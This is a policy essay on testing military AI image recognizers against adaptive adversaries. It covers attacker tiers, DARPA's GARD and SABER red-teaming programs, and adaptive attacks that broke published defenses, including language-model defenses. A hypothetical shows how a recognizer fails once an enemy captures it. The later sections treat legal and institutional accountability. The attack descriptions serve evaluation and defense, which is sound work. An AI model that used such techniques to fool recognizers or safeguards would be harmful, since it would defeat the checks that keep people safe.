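The middle three attackers used the same method for the same number of steps, so the model's score fell from 86 to 50 percent because of what they could practice on. With more time, the attacker in the last row brought the score down to 46 percent. A developer who reported that the model scored 86 percent under attack and a critic who reported 46 would both be telling the truth.

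Developers have often reported flattering figures without meaning to. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defenses whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers, and broke all 13 by tailoring the attack to each defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for defenses of language models. Most of the 12 defenses it covers were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

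The researchers chose which defenses to attack, so these studies don't show that every defense will collapse. The model that Madry and colleagues trained is a partial exception. When Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a version of it with a stronger set of methods, it still scored about 44 percent, which is poor for a weapon but close to the published score.

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning, and that this is one reason companies have not made defenses against sophisticated attacks a priority. The title refers to the pixel-by-pixel calculation that an attacker can make with a copy of the model.

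A later survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), supports part of this. It compared the six most studied kinds of attack with how 271 industry practitioners used AI. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often gave the attacker information that outsiders seldom have.

Neither study was about armies. A criminal who can't fool one company's filter can try another, but an army whose launchers keep getting hit by one kind of drone has a strong reason to spend money on defeating that drone. Criminals' habits are therefore a poor guide to the most an enemy might do, though they may help predict what it will try first. For that reason, even a red team with the complete model should have to try smoke, mud and cheap netting.

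### Tiers of attacker

A tier scheme is meant to match the strength of the test to the importance of the system. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, sorted cyber attackers into six tiers. Attackers in the lowest two tiers mainly exploit known flaws. Those in the middle two have the money and skill to discover new ones. Those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with products before delivery. The board did not think the military could defend everything against the top tiers, and recommended concentrating on the forces that mattered most.

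The Joint Staff's guide to writing cyber requirements for new weapons uses five tiers. A weapon's sponsor picks the tier by estimating "the most likely, greatest risk" where the system will operate. The sponsor then combines the tier with the type of mission, the system's dependence on networks and the harm a compromise would do to get a risk category from 0 to 5, which determines how strong the protections must be. A sponsor can do this before a VOLT report exists, using unclassified warnings about what particular countries have done. The Joint Staff reviewed more than 340 requirements documents for cyber survivability between January 2017 and July 2022, so the process can handle many programs.

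A tier is easy to put in a contract, and it lets an official compare two programs. It also limits cost. Joint Staff guidance warns that asking for more protections than the category needs could lead to unintended expense.

The single number depends on some loose judgments, though, because the guide allows several ways of computing the category. In one of its examples, a minor support system that scores 4 for dependence on networks and 1 on everything else could be put in category 1. A few pages later, the guide describes a rule that puts a system in category 4 if it scores 4 on any factor. Two careful offices could therefore give the same system very different protection. The guide says the process matters more than exactness, which is fair for a planning discussion but less so once the number is in a contract.

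Tiers based on money and organization also fit recognizers badly. A poor army with a captured drone may be more dangerous to the recognizer than a rich army without one, so tiers based on the enemy's access to it would make more sense. The guide's authority is also uncertain, because it was mandatory only for programs in the old joint requirements process.

### DARPA's two programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research, has run one program to defend machine learning and another to attack it.

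The first was GARD. DARPA's original call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes a four-year effort to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that work against whole classes of attack, and a way to test those defenses in realistic scenarios. The attackers were to range from one with full knowledge of the model to one who knew little about it and couldn't query it. DARPA also barred any organization that won work on the defenses from building the system that evaluated them, which avoids the conflict of interest described earlier for developers who define their own enemy.

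But the GARD program relied "exclusively on published attacks," including any that appeared while it ran, and did not allow teams to invent their own. This rule kept the experiments comparable, but it limited the enemy to methods already in the open literature, whereas Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by designing an attack for each defense.

GARD did produce tools. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, images for research on printed patches, and training materials. Armory lets researchers test their defenses against known attacks and change the scenarios, according to DARPA (2021). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools and that the program was due to wind down in fiscal 2024.

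The second program, SABER, began from the complaint that nobody had shown how well such attacks work in the field. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA argued that laboratory studies give only an upper limit on the danger, because the attacker in them usually has perfect control of the input and free access to the model. In the program manager's briefing to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) stated that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist, and that the department had no test grounds, adequate tools or rules for certifying such teams.

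SABER is supposed to build a model red team with a toolkit and test it in two nine-month exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail its missions. Each exercise has four week-long experiments. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline, and it is expected to do 40 percent better by the last. It may attack the scene, the sensors, the training data or the software around the model, but it gets no passwords or model files in advance.

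In later answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA added that the experiments would cover four levels of access, from the complete model ("white-box") down to "hidden-box." The team has no fixed limit on computing power, but DARPA will measure how much it uses. The program does not include improving the defenses, but the team will share its findings with the people who run the vehicles.

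DARPA judges the team by a single score:

1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and money the attack takes, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, suppose the first attack halves the vehicle's speed (*P* = 0.5) with *T* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.7. The score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the team later gets *T* down to 0.3 and *C* to 0.4, the score rises to 2.5, a gain of 50 percent, although the attack does no more damage than before. The threat to the vehicle's owners has still grown, because more enemies can now carry out the attack, but the owners couldn't tell from the score which of the three numbers had changed. DARPA says it wants the metric to show a range of trade-offs. The most useful thing it could give testers would be the separate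 figures for each level of access.

SABER has produced less so far, partly because it started late. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests. If the 24-month schedule began in February, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second ends in November 2027.

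The public documents describe SABER's attackers by their access and methods, not by country, so intelligence doesn't seem to have set their strength. It may still have some influence. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the National Security Agency and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation among the partners, and quotes Bastian on the intelligence community's interest. Much of the work is secret, and the exercise plans could draw on unpublished threat assessments. SABER is a first attempt to find out which attacks work in the field, so starting from the attacks is reasonable. A weapon program that borrowed the toolkit would still have to find out which attacks its own enemy could carry out.

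### Two recognizers that pass the same test

Suppose two companies offer recognizers for the armed drone. The requirement is to find at least 90 percent of launchers, so a miss rate above 10 percent fails. The testers try both against four attackers. Each has 30 days and may use any method available to the weaker ones. Analysts expect the enemy to be at level 2. (All the figures are invented.)

| Level | What the attacker has | A misses | B misses |
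|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary netting and smoke | 2% | 5% |
| **2 (expected)** | **Ten engineers and a substitute model trained on public pictures** | **4%** | **8%** |
| 3 | A captured recognizer that the engineers can query | 55% | 14% |
| 4 | The complete model, including its internal numbers | 90% | 25% |

If testing stops at level 2, both recognizers pass and A looks twice as good as B. In the next row, where the enemy has captured a drone, A does worse than B and misses more than half of the launchers.

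The choice depends on how likely level 3 is. If the enemy is at level 3 with probability *r* and otherwise at level 2, A misses 4 + 51*r* percent of launchers on average and B misses 8 + 6*r* percent. The two are equal when *r* is about 9 percent. If the analysts call level 2 "very likely" (80 to 95 percent) and rule out level 4, *r* could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent. A is better at 5 percent, where it misses 6.6 percent of launchers and B misses 8.3 percent, but B is much better at 20 percent, where it misses 9.2 percent and A misses 14.2 percent. The decision maker can therefore ask the analysts whether the chance of a captured recognizer is above or below 9 percent.

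The curve is useful even if the program has already bought A. Most of the added danger comes between levels 2 and 3, so a device that erases the recognizer when a drone crashes might be worth more than further training. Commanders would also know to stop relying on A after losing a drone intact, though the same loss would be only a minor problem with B.

Testing at four levels need not take four times as many trials, because a large difference takes far fewer trials to detect than a small one. At level 3, with only 30 trials for each recognizer, the 95 percent interval for the 41-point difference would run from about 19 to 63 points, which is enough to show that A has a serious problem. Testing both recognizers with 300 trials each at all four levels would take 2,400 trials. Keeping 300 each at level 2 but using 30 each at the other levels would reduce the total to 780. The larger expense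 is probably the red team, which has to prepare for every level.

The rows also provide a check on the red team. Each attacker can use the weaker ones' disguises, so if the measured miss rate clearly drops from one level to the next, the team did a poor job at the higher level.

### A minimum from intelligence, with exploration beyond it

The four answers can work together. Intelligence would set the minimum, and a weapon that failed against the assessed enemy would fail the test. A red team with more access and freedom would then look for failures beyond that minimum and report what it found.

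DoD's survivability manual already provides for both parts. In adversarial tests, testers imitate an enemy while a unit carries out its mission. In cooperative tests, they look for ways around a system's protections under conditions agreed with its owner. Testers could apply the minimum in the adversarial test and do most of the exploring in the cooperative one.

A busy program manager may ignore the red team's findings if they can't cause the weapon to fail its test, but if they can, there is no upper limit on the enemy it must face, and requirements would again be endless. A workable compromise would have the milestone decision authority answer each serious finding in writing, by ordering a fix, accepting the risk or asking intelligence to watch for it. The last option would also help the analysts, who would learn from the red team what kind of netting to look for in their photographs.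 Contractors would also need to know in advance that results above the minimum count when the department chooses between bids, because otherwise they have a strong reason to offer recognizer A.

The manual requires the program manager to ensure that resources are available for red teams, repairs and retesting. The person responsible for the budget therefore has to fund tests that may expose the weapon's flaws. A central fund would avoid that, and the Director's office would be the natural place for it, but the office is now too small to take on much more work. The two SABER contracts total $7.9 million, for a research program that attacks two systems and has other costs. A weapon program that borrowed the finished toolkit should need less. The program should set the amount before the first results arrive, so that nobody can cut it in response to bad results.

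Exploration also needs a stopping rule. The program could stop when four more weeks of work raise the worst miss rate by less than 2 percentage points. The results may level off because the recognizer has few weaknesses left or because the team has run out of ideas.

A second team, working separately, would help to tell the two apart. Suppose the first team finds 12 ways to defeat the recognizer and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it found about 60 percent of all the ways that exist. The total would then be 12/0.6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about 4. The real remainder is probably larger, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones first.

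If the estimate is that only a few remain, the program can reasonably stop testing and save the rest of the money for the next version of the recognizer. If the two teams' lists hardly overlap, it is too early to stop, even if neither team has found anything new for a month.

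## Who answers when the assumed enemy was too weak?

Suppose that in 2039 the armed drones search a valley and report no launchers. An American transport plane with 12 people aboard then flies through, and a launcher hidden under a printed cover shoots it down. People in at least seven positions signed or decided something that helped put the plane there, but no rule makes any of them answerable for assuming that the enemy couldn't hide a launcher this well. The families of those aboard would have almost no chance of winning a lawsuit against the government and an uncertain chance against the contractor. Congress, auditors and inquiries can find out what went wrong, but the best-known inquiry into a failure of US weapons intelligence did more to change organizations than to punish anyone.

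### What each signature covers

| Position | Signs or decides | Does not vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Threat modules and the VOLT report | The program's use of them |
| Validator (DIA or the service) | That the report is complete, sound in method and consistent | The forecast coming true |
| Requirements sponsor | The performance the weapon must reach | The enemy staying within reach of it |
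| Program manager | The budget, including stand-ins for the enemy | The intelligence |
| Operational testers | The accreditation of the stand-ins, and the results | Enemies outside the approved plan |
| Milestone decision authority | The move to production | The way commanders use the weapon |
| Commander | The mission | Anything about the weapon that nobody passed on |

The milestone decision authority comes closest to being accountable for the whole program. GAO says this official has overall responsibility for a program, but the specific accountability it mentions is for reporting on cost, schedule and performance.

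The Department of Defense instruction on acquisition intelligence assigns many duties to oversee, advise on, coordinate and review threat intelligence, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable for a forecast that turns out wrong. It comes closest by having the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisition keep a staff whose tasks include "measuring acquisition intelligence performance," but it doesn't explain what good performance would be.

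### Four histories of the same cover

An investigator would start by finding out what the analysts had written about printed covers, and when.

The assessment may have been wrong. In the earlier example, analysts in 2026 expected netting, smoke and decoys and thought computer-designed patterns unlikely. Responsibility for that error would seem to lie with the production center that wrote the module and with DIA, which validated the report. The rules on validation treat it as a fault if the analysts overlooked evidence in their files, such as a photograph of a prototype cover, and the validator failed to notice. But if the enemy's laboratory hadn't started work yet, the analysts had nothing to find. The rules name nobody to answer for that honest mistake, and it would be hard to say who should.

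The assessment may have been right but late. Suppose the 2036 module describes the covers, but the testers already have an approved plan and test with ordinary netting in 2037. Responsibility then depends on who had the evidence and when. The production center should answer if it had the evidence in 2034 and held it until the next edition. If the module came out on time, the program's own intelligence analyst is at fault if he or she never passed it on, and the program manager is at fault if he or she received it and did nothing. The secretary of the service, above them all, is supposed to oversee whether the program is keeping ahead of the threat. A late warning may still break no rule, since the Air Force and Space Force require advance warnings only "as able."

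The assessment may have been right and on time, but nobody put the covers into a test. This is probably the easiest failure to trace, because the master plan must include the expected cost of threat representations. If the VOLT report describes the covers and the budget has no money for them, the program manager left them out, and either the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation or the milestone decision authority approved the plan anyway. Responsibility for a weak imitation is much harder to assign, because no rule sets a minimum strength for a simulated attack on AI.

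If the testers found the weakness and the milestone decision authority approved production anyway, one official made the decision and can be asked to explain it. That decision may have been right if the alternative was to send pilots to look for the launchers. A commander who knew that printed covers defeat the recognizer answers for sending the plane without another look at the valley, but one who never saw the finding does not. Acquisition strategies must describe the remaining risk "to inform stakeholders," though the instruction doesn't say that the commander is one of them.

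DoD operational testing policy requires planners to allow time and money to correct weaknesses and verify the corrections before the next decision. A program that skipped this step would have trouble claiming that it had carefully weighed the risk before accepting it.

### The families against the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for harm caused by its employees' negligence, roughly as they could sue a private employer. The analysts and the program manager would not personally have to pay damages, because a 1988 law makes the government the defendant in place of employees sued for negligence in the course of their work.

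The families of the military crew would lose under *Feres v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't cover injuries "incident to" military service, although Congress had written no such exception. Judges have criticized the decision ever since. In November 2025 the justices declined to reconsider it in *Beck v. United States*. Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was off duty and riding his motorcycle home to lunch when a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van into his path. The lower courts refused to let his widow sue. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to take the case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that *Feres* produces "deeply unfair results" but thought Congress should be the one to change it. Being shot down on a mission is more clearly incident to service than riding home to lunch, so the crew's families have no realistic hope of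 suing.

Claims over any civilians on the plane would face other exclusions in the act. FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 2680* shows that it excludes claims arising out of the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war," and also "any claim arising in a foreign country." The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the foreign-country exclusion applies whenever the injury happened abroad, even if someone made the careless decision in the United States. The families of people who died overseas therefore could not avoid that exclusion by showing that a weak threat assessment was written in Ohio.

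The nearest precedent for a recognizer is the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the computerized Aegis air-defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the Navy for operating the ship negligently and the manufacturers for defects in the design of Aegis. The court held that the combatant-activities exception protected the government regardless of how advanced the missiles were or how careful the crew had been. It reasoned that Congress didn't want troops worrying about lawsuits during battle, and that it would make little sense to compensate only those of a war's many innocent victims who were killed by negligence rather than deliberate violence. The same reasoning would apply to people killed in a truck that the drone mistook for a launcher.

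That leaves accidents at home, such as a drone on a training flight in Nevada that injures a rancher. The government would probably rely on the discretionary-function exception, which protects officials' policy choices, even bad ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* divides the test into two parts: whether the official had a choice, and whether policy considerations influence choices of that kind. The exception doesn't cover an official who breaks a specific, mandatory rule, because that official had no choice to make.

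Department rules require testers of AI-enabled weapons to include evasion attacks, so a program that left them out might lose the exception. A program that tested only a very weak evasion attack would probably keep it, because the rules leave the attacker's strength to judgment. If the department wrote a minimum strength into its manual, the tests would improve, but its legal position would weaken slightly.

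### Would a weak threat specification protect the contractor?

With the government out of reach, the families would turn to the company that made the recognizer. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived the crash of his helicopter off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. The escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded his father $725,000. By five votes to four, the justices held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

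1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the contractor warned the United States of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia based the defense on the discretionary-function exception. Designing a weapon involves trading safety against combat effectiveness. If juries could hold contractors liable for the government's choice, contractors would raise their prices and the government would ultimately pay. The first two conditions ensure that a government officer considered the disputed feature. The third removes a contractor's incentive to keep quiet about a danger for fear of losing the contract.

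Whether this defense would protect the recognizer's maker depends on what the government approved. Suppose the contract says only that the recognizer must find 90 percent of launchers under any of four listed covers. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar example, in which the government orders an air conditioner by cooling capacity. The manufacturer can deliver that capacity and still add a safety feature that state law requires, so it has no defense if it leaves the feature out. Likewise, the recognizer's maker could have met the contract and also made the recognizer resist a fifth pattern. On this reading, a weak list of threats gives the contractor little protection.

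Suppose the department's officials see the test results for both recognizers from the previous section. A is better against the expected enemy, and B is far better against an enemy who has captured a drone. The officials choose A. That looks like the decision about the hatch in Boyle. Officers weighed the feature that later failed and preferred it, so a court would probably protect the company.

Many real contracts would fall somewhere between these two. The Department of Defense instruction directs programs to turn the threat into engineering specifications "that exceed threat parameters," which can be done fairly precisely for a jammer's power but only very imprecisely for a disguise. The government could also approve the exact file of numbers that makes up the recognizer. That would be the most precise specification possible, but no officer could tell from reading the file that the recognizer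 fails under a certain pattern. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Boyle*, warned that approval might be "perhaps no more than a rubber stamp from a federal procurement officer." A federal appeals court in New Orleans held the following year that a rubber stamp doesn't count as approval. Judges would have to decide what counts as more than a rubber stamp when nobody can interpret the file.

The closest decided case may be a suit over a Marine Osprey aircraft. One of its engines failed after taking in sand during a landing, and the plaintiffs claimed that the sand was corrosive, according to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit*. The court threw out the claims under the contractor defense. Like a printed cover, the sand was something harmful that the machine met in use, but nobody had designed it to defeat that engine. No court seems to have decided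 whether a description of the enemy, rather than the equipment, can be a reasonably precise specification.

The vendor described earlier, which left the 5 successful attacks out of its report, could lose the defense under the duty to warn because it withheld a known danger. A vendor that ran no attacks would have nothing to disclose. The justices declined to adopt a stricter rule that would have required a contractor that played a real part in the design to warn the government and tell it about reasonable alternatives. This was partly because they didn't want to discourage contractors from taking part in design. *Boyle* therefore gives a company a good reason to report the dangers it finds but no reason to look for them, so the contract has to supply one.

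### Combat, secrets and a decision from April 2026

The shootdown happened in combat, which used to give contractors a second defense. In *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit also rejected the claims against the makers of Aegis, because neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), a federal trial judge in the Central District of California extended this rule to American victims. A Maverick missile fired from an American plane had killed six Marines in the Gulf War, and their families blamed a manufacturing defect. The judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that wartime production has to be fast and that the government can discipline a bad contractor by ending its contracts or prosecuting it.

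The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) makes that much harder to sustain. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan set off a bomb he had built there. The Army found that the contractor, Fluor, had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor. The justices let the suit go ahead by six votes to three, holding that a contractor in a war zone isn't protected for conduct the government neither ordered nor authorized.

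*Hencely* concerned services at a base, so its effect on weapon makers is uncertain. *Bentzlin* looks doubtful today, because the government did not order a missile with a manufacturing defect. *Koohi* may survive in part, because nobody owes the enemy a duty of care. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) concludes that *Hencely* displaced the broader protection that several appeals courts had recognized, and notes that Congress could restore it by statute. Congress has already protected contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors were expected to rethink their risks and prices.

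The contractor's liability for the recognizer now seems to depend on whether the failure came from the government's choices or from something the contractor did on its own. If the contractor promised to train the recognizer on disguised launchers and didn't, *Hencely* helps the families. If it built exactly what the department asked for, and the department asked for too little, *Boyle* probably helps the contractor. The fault then lies with the government, which the families can't sue.

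Even a strong claim might fail for lack of evidence. In *Bentzlin*, the Secretary of the Air Force and the acting Secretary of Defense invoked the state-secrets privilege over the missile's capabilities and the tactics of the plane that fired it. A VOLT report would be at least as sensitive. In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that Fluor would blame the military, demand its documents and cross-examine its commanders. The maker of a failed recognizer would do the same, because its best defense is that the government described the wrong enemy.

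### Auditors and inquiries

Most people who can read the classified assessment work outside the courts. Congressional committees can hold closed hearings and cut a program's budget. GAO can trace a decision through the files, as it did with the Missile Defense Agency's threat models. But it can only recommend changes, and the Defense Department took years to carry out those it had accepted. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena documents and refer a suspected crime to prosecutors. The office's independence is limited, as President Donald Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed its head and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

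A law from the 1980s requires the department to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major program rises by 15 percent over its current estimate. At 25 percent, the department must end the program unless it certifies that the program should continue. The instruction on acquisition intelligence contains no comparable duty to tell Congress when an enemy becomes too capable for a weapon. A breach of a critical intelligence parameter goes instead to a board inside the department.

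The fullest inquiry into failed weapons intelligence was carried out by the commission that President George W. Bush set up in 2004 to study the assessments of Iraq. Led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, it reported in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These analysts had overestimated the enemy, the opposite of the error over the valley, but the inquiry shows what tends to happen to the people involved.

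Organizations changed a good deal. The commission made 74 recommendations, and the White House accepted 70 within three months. The government created a center to coordinate intelligence on the spread of weapons and combined the FBI's national-security work under one head. Congress had created the office of Director of National Intelligence a few months before the report. The commissioners also urged the new director to hold three organizations to account for their part in the errors and to consider reorganizing them.

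One of the three was the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the kind of production center that writes threat modules. Iraq had bought aluminum tubes for rockets, but the center's rocket experts judged that use very unlikely, which supported the theory that Iraq wanted the tubes for enriching uranium. In May 2005 The Washington Post reported that two of the center's analysts who had worked on the tubes had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had resigned in 2004, citing personal reasons, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December.

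The awards may have been for other work, and an honest error isn't misconduct. But an error that helped justify a war had little visible effect on careers, so nobody should expect an error about camouflage to have more. The commission also had no authority to examine how political leaders had used the intelligence. If an inquiry into the drone had the same restriction, it could study the VOLT report but not the decision to leave printed covers out of the test.

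### The problem of many hands

The usual name for this difficulty, the problem of many hands, comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argued that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for what a government does, because many officials contribute to it in many ways.

Extra hands can also make the failure itself more likely. Suppose each of the seven people in the table would have a 50 percent chance of noticing the missing covers if they looked carefully. The chance that all seven would miss them is less than 1 percent. If each relies on the other six and gives the matter only a glance, with a 10 percent chance of noticing, the chance that all seven miss them is about 48 percent. (Both cases assume that they look independently, which flatters them.)

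One traditional reply is to blame the person at the top. This guarantees that somebody is held responsible, and it gives the milestone decision authority a reason to ask awkward questions. But that official can't personally check an image pattern, and a subordinate who hid the problem would escape blame. Another reply is to blame the whole organization. This suits an honest forecasting error in which no individual did anything wrong. But it also blames the analyst who warned about printed covers as much as the manager who ignored the warning.

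Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, holding them responsible to the extent that they contributed to the outcome, unless they were excusably ignorant or acted under compulsion. A program manager who removed the covers from the threat list is still responsible even if three other people approved the list. Ignorance of the covers excuses an analyst who had no evidence of them, but not one who never opened the file. Mark Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), also favored individual responsibility, and argued that organizations must then give their employees enough room to object.

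Judging individuals does not fully assign responsibility when seven people each make a small, forgivable omission and a plane goes down. Thompson returned to this problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), proposing that particular officials be made responsible in advance for how an organization is designed. For the drone, one official would have to make sure that somebody had covered every part of the adversary bound. If nobody had asked who was responsible for the question of printed covers, that official would answer for the omission, even though others had written the forecast and run the test.

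### Where a nuclear plant's duty ends

Civilian nuclear power has something close to this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, formally sets how strong an attacker every plant must be able to stop. It issues a design basis threat, which specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes this as the threat that plants must be prepared for to protect the public adequately. The design basis threat isn't meant to be the worst possible attack.

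The NRC wrote the first version of its design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added truck bombs after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. In April 2003, after the September 11 attacks, it raised the number of attackers and the size of the bomb. The NRC doesn't collect intelligence itself. Its threat analysts review what other agencies send, use a screening tool to judge which terrorist capabilities belong in the design basis threat, and make recommendations to the commissioners, who make the final decision.

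Under an older rule, 10 CFR 50.13, nuclear plant operators need not defend against an attack by an "enemy of the United States," whether a foreign government or another person. The rule dates from 1967 and arose from concern that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. A company with private guards can't fight a foreign air force, so the rule leaves that to the government. In 2003 the NRC did not use the rule to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda, but it did say that private guards couldn't reasonably be expected to stop every threat, such as an attack from the air.

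GAO found the process for the 2003 revision generally logical but objected to how it ended. The threat analysts had sent a draft to the nuclear industry, which opposed including certain weapons, arguing that some were too expensive to defend against and others were typical of an enemy of the United States. The analysts then dropped some of them. NRC officials attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence and to the reasonableness of the defenses, but GAO thought the process made it look as if the industry had decided what it could afford. The commissioners then removed two weapons that the analysts considered plausible, without stating criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably face.

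In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called the industry's influence inappropriate. GAO's milder wording is easier to defend, because GAO found an appearance of influence and could not know what the analysts would have done without the meetings.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a further revision and listed 12 factors for the NRC to consider. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the factors included large explosives and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates. The NRC's new rule, issued in March 2007, added cyberattacks, among other things. GAO marked its recommendation on criteria as implemented.

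The NRC also tests the plants by staging mock attacks. By November 2005 it had tested 20 of the 65 sites under its new program, and most of those 20 had done well. At one exercise that GAO's staff watched, a leak about the planned attack may have helped the guards. A red team that attacks a recognizer also needs to keep its plans secret from the defenders.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with more flexible ones. The NRC presents this as a focus on "credible risks" in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* and gives efficiency as a purpose in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could dramatically weaken their protection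 to save money.

### A design basis threat for the recognizer

Under the nuclear arrangement, the operator is responsible for threats within the design basis threat, and the government for those outside it. For the drone, the contractor could be responsible for how well the recognizer performs against the enemy described in the contract, and a named official for the description itself. Threats outside that description would be the responsibility of the commander, who can send a second sensor or avoid the valley, but only if someone has explained which threats the description covers.

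The department would first need to separate the person who sets the threat from the people who must meet it. The NRC doesn't own the plants it regulates, but the department buys the drone, validates the threat assessment and approves the test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the most independent official available and already reports to Congress. Since the staff cuts, the Director couldn't sign a threat description for every program, but might manage it for the few weapons whose failure would cause the most deaths.

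The official would also need the power to choose a weaker enemy than the analysts recommend, as the NRC's commissioners did. Their example suggests the official should have to give the reason in writing. Suppose the analysts think the enemy will probably capture a drone, and the official leaves capture out of the test. If the reason is that capture is implausible, the official is overruling the analysts and should answer for it if the enemy does capture one. If the reason is cost, the service that set the budget shares the responsibility. If the reason is that commanders can stop relying on the recognizer after a capture, somebody has to make sure they know to stop.

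The exemption for enemies of the United States can't carry over to weapons, because weapons are built to face those enemies. Its history is still a warning that when a rule divides threats to decide who pays, the people who would have to pay will argue that the difficult threats are someone else's responsibility.

### Would penalties make analysts exaggerate?

One objection to holding analysts responsible is that they would protect themselves by describing a stronger enemy. Suppose an analyst believes that any number of launchers from 0 to 200 is equally likely to have printed covers. If the analyst is penalized equally for each launcher too many or too few in the forecast, the safest figure to report is 100. If the penalty for each launcher too few is nine times as large, the safest figure is 180. The program would then prepare for almost twice as many covers, even though the analyst's view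 of the enemy hasn't changed.

Experience supports the objection, even in cases without formal penalties. American analysts missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War of 1991, and the Silberman-Robb commission thought that this embarrassment had made them readier to assume the worst in 2002. The inflated bomber forecasts of the 1950s show that the military services are already inclined to overestimate an enemy without such pressure.

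A penalty that counts errors in both directions avoids most of this. Under the Brier score, an analyst who believes there is a 30 percent chance of printed covers can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 30 percent and a much worse 0.57 for reporting 90 percent, so exaggeration hurts the analyst's record. The method works only over many forecasts, and only if analysts give numbers. If a bad score could end a career, many analysts would write "may" instead of a number, which would leave nothing to score.

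It would be safer to punish analysts only for conduct they control, such as ignoring a photograph or failing to send a warning, and to use the scores to find which kinds of forecast need more margin. The objection is also much weaker against penalties for the other people in the table. A program manager who has to answer for removing printed covers from a test might pay for some unnecessary covers, but can't inflate the forecast, because someone else wrote it.
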